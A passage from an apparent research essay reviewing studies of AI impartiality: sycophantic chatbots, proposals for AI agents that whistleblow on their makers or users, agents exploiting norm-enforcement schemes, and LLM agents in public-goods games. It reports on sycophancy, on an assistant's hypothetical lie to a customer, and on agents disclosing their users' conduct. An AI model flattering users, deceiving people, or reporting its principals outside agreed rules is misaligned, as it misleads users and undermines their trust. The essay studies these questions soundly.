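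A third party who takes sides can make a quarrel worse. In another study by Cheng and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. On the rating scale, those who talked to a sycophantic version became about one point more certain that they were in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

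Favouritism towards users may also depend on which group they belong to. Klem and Peters cite work by Maltbie and Raval in which models were particularly sycophantic towards users described as Hispanic. But flattering a user is different from favouring that user over someone else. To test for favouritism, researchers would have to swap the groups of the two people in a quarrel and keep everything else the same.

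### Reporting the user, or the maker

An assistant that finds misconduct could also report it. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that AI agents should be able to do so, but only under rules society has worked out in advance. They point out that an agent serves at least two parties, the company that made it and the person who uses it. They reserve "whistleblowing" for reports about the company. Disclosing what a user has done is a breach of confidence, which might be justified in some cases, as it sometimes is for a doctor.

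Their main example is the pop-up that asks website visitors for permission to collect their data. Studies have found that some sites collect the data even when visitors refuse. A program that noticed this would first inform the company, then an independent auditor if nothing changed, and finally a regulator. In urgent cases it could skip the first step. Before treating a report as whistleblowing, an institution would check that the program had privileged access to the information and that reliable evidence did not contradict its claim.

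This is a reasonable scheme for exposing companies, though Slavkovik and colleagues admit that companies have little reason to build it. It would help the tourist much less, because the stallholder's assistant would be disclosing its own user's misconduct, which would require an exception to confidentiality. Their discussion of such exceptions includes a plot for a terrorist attack, which is far more serious than a missing ten.

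Any such scheme must also guard against false reports. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, July 2026) describes simulations in which badly behaved agents exploited simple enforcement schemes to gain an advantage over competitors, while better-designed schemes resisted this exploitation.

### Do groups of models have norms?

Members of a group may all contribute to a common project because they share a norm, because they are copying one another, or because they hope for favours in return. Muralidharan, Kwak and An tried to distinguish these explanations in *Behavior is Not Enough* (September 2026). They used four small models: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Twelve agents played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, an agent received 10 points and decided how many to put into a pot, which grew by 60% before the group divided it equally. As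 at the irrigation ditch, each agent earned the most by keeping its points and letting the others contribute.

After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what members typically gave and what amount was socially acceptable. Asking these questions raised contributions with all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The agents' answers became more alike over time, though they agreed more about what members gave than about what they should give. An agent that had given less than it considered acceptable usually gave more in the next round, making up about a fifth of the difference. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, but it often declined to name an acceptable amount.

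The agents also rated each other, and in some conditions the ratings influenced who played with whom. Agents that gave little lost opportunities to join groups, much as a bad hunting partner would, but this hardly increased their later contributions. Talking beforehand had a much larger effect on contributions.

These answers do not establish that the agents had a norm, because the researchers included each agent's answers in its later instructions. An agent that had written that 7 points was acceptable would see that figure again before deciding. The experiment therefore shows that a stated expectation can influence a model's behaviour, but not that the model has an expectation when nobody asks for one. Muralidharan and colleagues do not treat the answers as human-like mental states. The agents were also interested parties, since each lost points when another member gave too little.

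*Exploit or conform?* (Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2026) comes closer to what George Herbert Mead meant by taking the attitude of the community. It tested Qwen 3.8, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer on a game in which two people each gain $3 if at least one of them does a job. The job costs $1.50, which they split if both do it. A user asked the model what to do, and the study varied how many people in the user's community thought doing the job was good.

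Without further guidance, the models generally became less likely to recommend doing the job as more of the community approved of it, probably because a user who expects the other person to do the job can save the $1.50. The trend reversed when the user also mentioned wanting to conform to the community and act consistently. The models could therefore use the community's attitude to predict what the other person would do without treating it as a standard for the user. But the user had not mentioned caring what others thought, so the models may only have assumed that the user didn't care.

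### Imitating a bystander

A model could behave like an impartial bystander in all these experiments without judging from an impartial standpoint. Models learn from human writing, which probably includes Fehr and Fischbacher's paper, Jordan and colleagues' paper, and many stories in which decent people stand up to cheats. Liu and colleagues asked for numerical ratings partly so that models would rely less on remembered phrases, but the game was a close copy of a famous one.

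Simulations of how morality evolved have a similar problem. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated hunter-gatherer society in which agents run by language models could hunt, share food, rob each other and have children. Each agent was instructed to be selfish, devoted to its relatives, good to those who shared its moral concern, or good to everyone, and children inherited their parents' type. Across 20 runs, selfish agents did badly, while the last two types survived most reliably. Zhou and colleagues accept that the agents were following instructions, and study only which type spreads. The method is suited to that question, but it can't show how an agent without a moral outlook would acquire one.

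Models also do not always work out what to do from the situation in front of them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, June 2026) compared six sizes of Qwen 2.5 with people in another game where players contribute to a common pot. People usually give less over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models gave more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, yet they did not cut their contributions in a round they knew was the last. Teo concludes that they retrieve a way of playing that suits the general type of game. This may not hold for other models, since Teo also cites a comparison of 25 models that did stop cooperating in the final round.

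Learning by imitation does not settle whether a model judges impartially, because the three-year-olds who corrected a puppet had also spent years listening to adults. A better test is whether the model applies the same standard when the familiar cues are missing. Researchers could invent a wrong that resembles no published experiment and give the model all the facts. They would then vary only who committed the wrong and whether the question came from the wrongdoer, the victim, a stranger or the company that made the model. An impartial model would give the same verdict each time. Researchers would also need to change a relevant fact and check that the verdict changed, because otherwise a model that condemned everybody would pass.

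The model would have to do this without a persona or a reminder to be fair, even when a different verdict would help it complete a task. A sceptic could still say that its makers had trained it to give symmetrical answers. For stronger evidence, researchers could look for an internal state that seems to represent what anyone in a given role owes to others, then alter it and see whether the model's verdicts on users and strangers change together.

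Researchers could also test whether the model applies the standard to itself. Suppose the model, acting as the stallholder's assistant, has falsely told the tourist that she paid with a ten. Researchers could show the model the exchange with the names removed and ask whether the sender did wrong, then reveal that the model was the sender and ask again. If it applies the standard to itself, it should give the same verdict both times and refuse the next time the stallholder asks for such a lie.
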